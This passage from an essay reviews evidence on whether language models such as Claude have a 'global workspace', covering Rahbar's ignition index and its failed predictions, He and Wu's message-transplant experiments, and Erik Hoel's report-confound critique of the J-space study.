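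A language model could have a high Ignition Index without having a threshold. This would happen if information appeared suddenly at layer 12, but in an amount always proportional to the strength of the input. A model could also have a low index and still respond to input strength in the all-or-none way that Del Cul's test requires, if information built up evenly through all the layers but only when the input exceeded a certain strength. A brain response can also begin suddenly and still grow smoothly with the stimulus, as in the first case.

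Rahbar damaged the text to six different degrees, so his data could support a closer equivalent of Del Cul's test. For each layer, he could fit accuracy against the strength of the input and check whether the curve becomes steeper in later layers. Even then, average accuracy could not show whether individual responses fell into two groups.

Rahbar had registered four hypotheses, and by his own count three were not confirmed as predicted:

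| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Huginn, which passes information repeatedly through the same layers, scores highest and Mamba lowest | Mamba had the lowest average, but Huginn scored 111.0, below the average transformer |
| Larger models of the same family score higher | Scores often peaked at a middle size or fell |
| Stronger input produces a higher score | Several models scored highest on badly damaged text |
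| The score jumps during training when attention circuits for copying patterns form, at about step 2,000, then keeps rising | One model jumped at step 256 and another showed no clear jump |

After the first prediction failed, Rahbar measured Huginn across its repeated passes instead of across its depth and got 234.8. This result fits the idea that loops produce ignition, but he chose the new measure after seeing the first one, so it needs a separate test.

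The result for damaged text is the most serious problem for the index. According to workspace theory, a weak stimulus should fail to ignite the workspace, so if the index is highest when little of the input remains, it cannot be measuring ignition in that sense. Rahbar notes that most fits at the maximum came from badly damaged text, where the probes performed near chance and the curves were unreliable.

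### Does anything use the broadcast?

A broadcast matters only if other parts of the system use it. Two preprints that build on the J-space study address this use more directly. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, distinguish a module that combines a broadcast with its own knowledge from one that merely passes on a finished answer. Cutting the connection harms both kinds of module, so removing a workspace does not show which kind is present.

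Their solution is to transplant a message between two situations. In the first, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. One module stores who has the football, and another stores where everyone is. The researchers take the first module's message from the second situation, insert it into the first, and ask where the football is. The location module will answer "room" if the message has no effect on it, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer from the message, and "hospital" only if it uses the name Bill from the message to retrieve his location from its own memory.

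In a small language model that He and Wu built with a workspace, transplanting a message produced the combined answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the transplant. When they kept the transplanted message but restored what the location module had originally looked up, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message therefore worked by changing what the module retrieved. In another comparison, two models that differed only in their training data depended equally on the workspace, but one combined information while the other passed on answers.

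This is stronger evidence of broadcast than any human marker provides, because it identifies the sender, the receiver and what the receiver did. But He and Wu designed their main model so that the workspace was the only route between its modules. Claude has no clearly separate modules, and the closest evidence for it comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who replaced the J-space direction for France with the one for China. After this same replacement, Claude answered different questions with China's capital, language and continent, which suggests that later layers combined the new content with their own knowledge. Across all 16 kinds of question tested, including ones about months and animals, such replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials.

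Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to models that combine images and text. They could read concepts such as *bicycle* from individual patches of an image before the model combined the image with the question. After that, the question affected which concepts were easy to read. For instance, asking about an object's colour could make the colour easier to read than the object's name. When they trained a model, concepts became readable early, but the question didn't reliably affect which ones were readable until later. Changing the concepts inside the model could also redirect its answers.

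Huang and Wang say they are not claiming that these models are conscious. Their method would suit the contrast experiment that Dehaene and Naccache propose, since it can follow a picture from the image-processing layers into the layers that produce language. But selection in these models depends on the question, much as the P3b depends on the task, and that dependence was a reason to doubt that the P3b marks awareness.

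### The report confound inside the machine

The Jacobian lens selects representations by their tendency to make the model say something, so it may have the same report problem as the human experiments. It is therefore unsurprising that these representations support verbal report.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes this objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, where he calls the problem "strict dependency". If a theory equates consciousness with the information a system can report, and the system's reports are the only evidence that it is conscious, then the theory's predictions and the evidence come from the same source. They can never conflict, so no experiment could refute the theory.

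Hoel thinks that most of the study's results have less exciting explanations. Ignition may just be the point at which a model settles on an interpretation, and broadcast may only mean that later layers are more likely to use reportable information. He also criticises where the study ends the workspace. The last layers contain the most directly reportable information, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude them because those layers mostly represent the next word, a judgement they concede was "somewhat post-hoc".

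J-space in Sonnet 4.5 divides into early, middle and late blocks of layers, which is one finding that the method did not guarantee. Hoel points to an early analysis of openly available models, by someone at the company Prime Intellect, that did not show the same sharp blocks. He does not rely heavily on it because it is not his own, and he notes that it was not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues say that the transitions were more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers exaggerated their sharpness.

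The best reply to Hoel is that the model also uses the same representations in reasoning that it never reports. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of *spider* with that of *ant* in the question about legs, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, although it named neither animal. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, replacing that step changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70 percent of the time. They also asked Claude to avoid naming a concept that a passage implied. Removing the concept from the early part of J-space made Claude fail at this roughly five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked.

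Gurnee and colleagues also identified hidden steps without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split each average into the part inside J-space and the much larger part outside it. Replacing the part inside changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the part outside. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they prevented the change from re-entering J-space. Identifying the steps without the lens partly separates how they chose the representations from what they tested.

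Information can influence a model's words without appearing in J-space. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed length, it tracked the length well enough to break each line in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in J-space. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length, and at even more positions when they asked only for the number's first letter, which required Claude to use the number without stating it. Hoel asks how reportable information could fail to be involved in reasoning, but the study could have found that it played no special part in steps like this.

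This reply supports J-space as a marker of access but does not entirely remove the confound, because reasoning without reporting is still a task. The human no-report experiments were designed to find out what remains when people have no use for a stimulus, and one of Claude's results comes close to that condition. When Claude continued a Spanish passage, the word *Spanish* appeared in J-space about as often as when the researchers asked which language the passage was in. Replacing *Spanish* with *French* in J-space did not stop Claude from writing in Spanish. Information can therefore be in J-space without the current task depending on it, much as a person might notice an irrelevant shape.

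Researchers can judge whether a person saw the shape by asking about it later or by using eye movements. Neither method has an established equivalent in a language model. Asking Claude about the passage can bring the answer into J-space, and no reflex shows what, if anything, Claude was aware of before the question.

Models that produce pictures as well as words might help separate access from verbal report. Gurnee and colleagues expect that such a model could develop a visual part of its workspace. Researchers could select one set of representations by their effect on the model's words and another by their effect on its pictures, then test both sets on problems whose intermediate steps the model neither states nor draws. If both methods selected the same representations, and these carried those steps, the workspace would not be a product of selecting for words. If the sets differed, each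 method might be detecting preparation for one kind of output.
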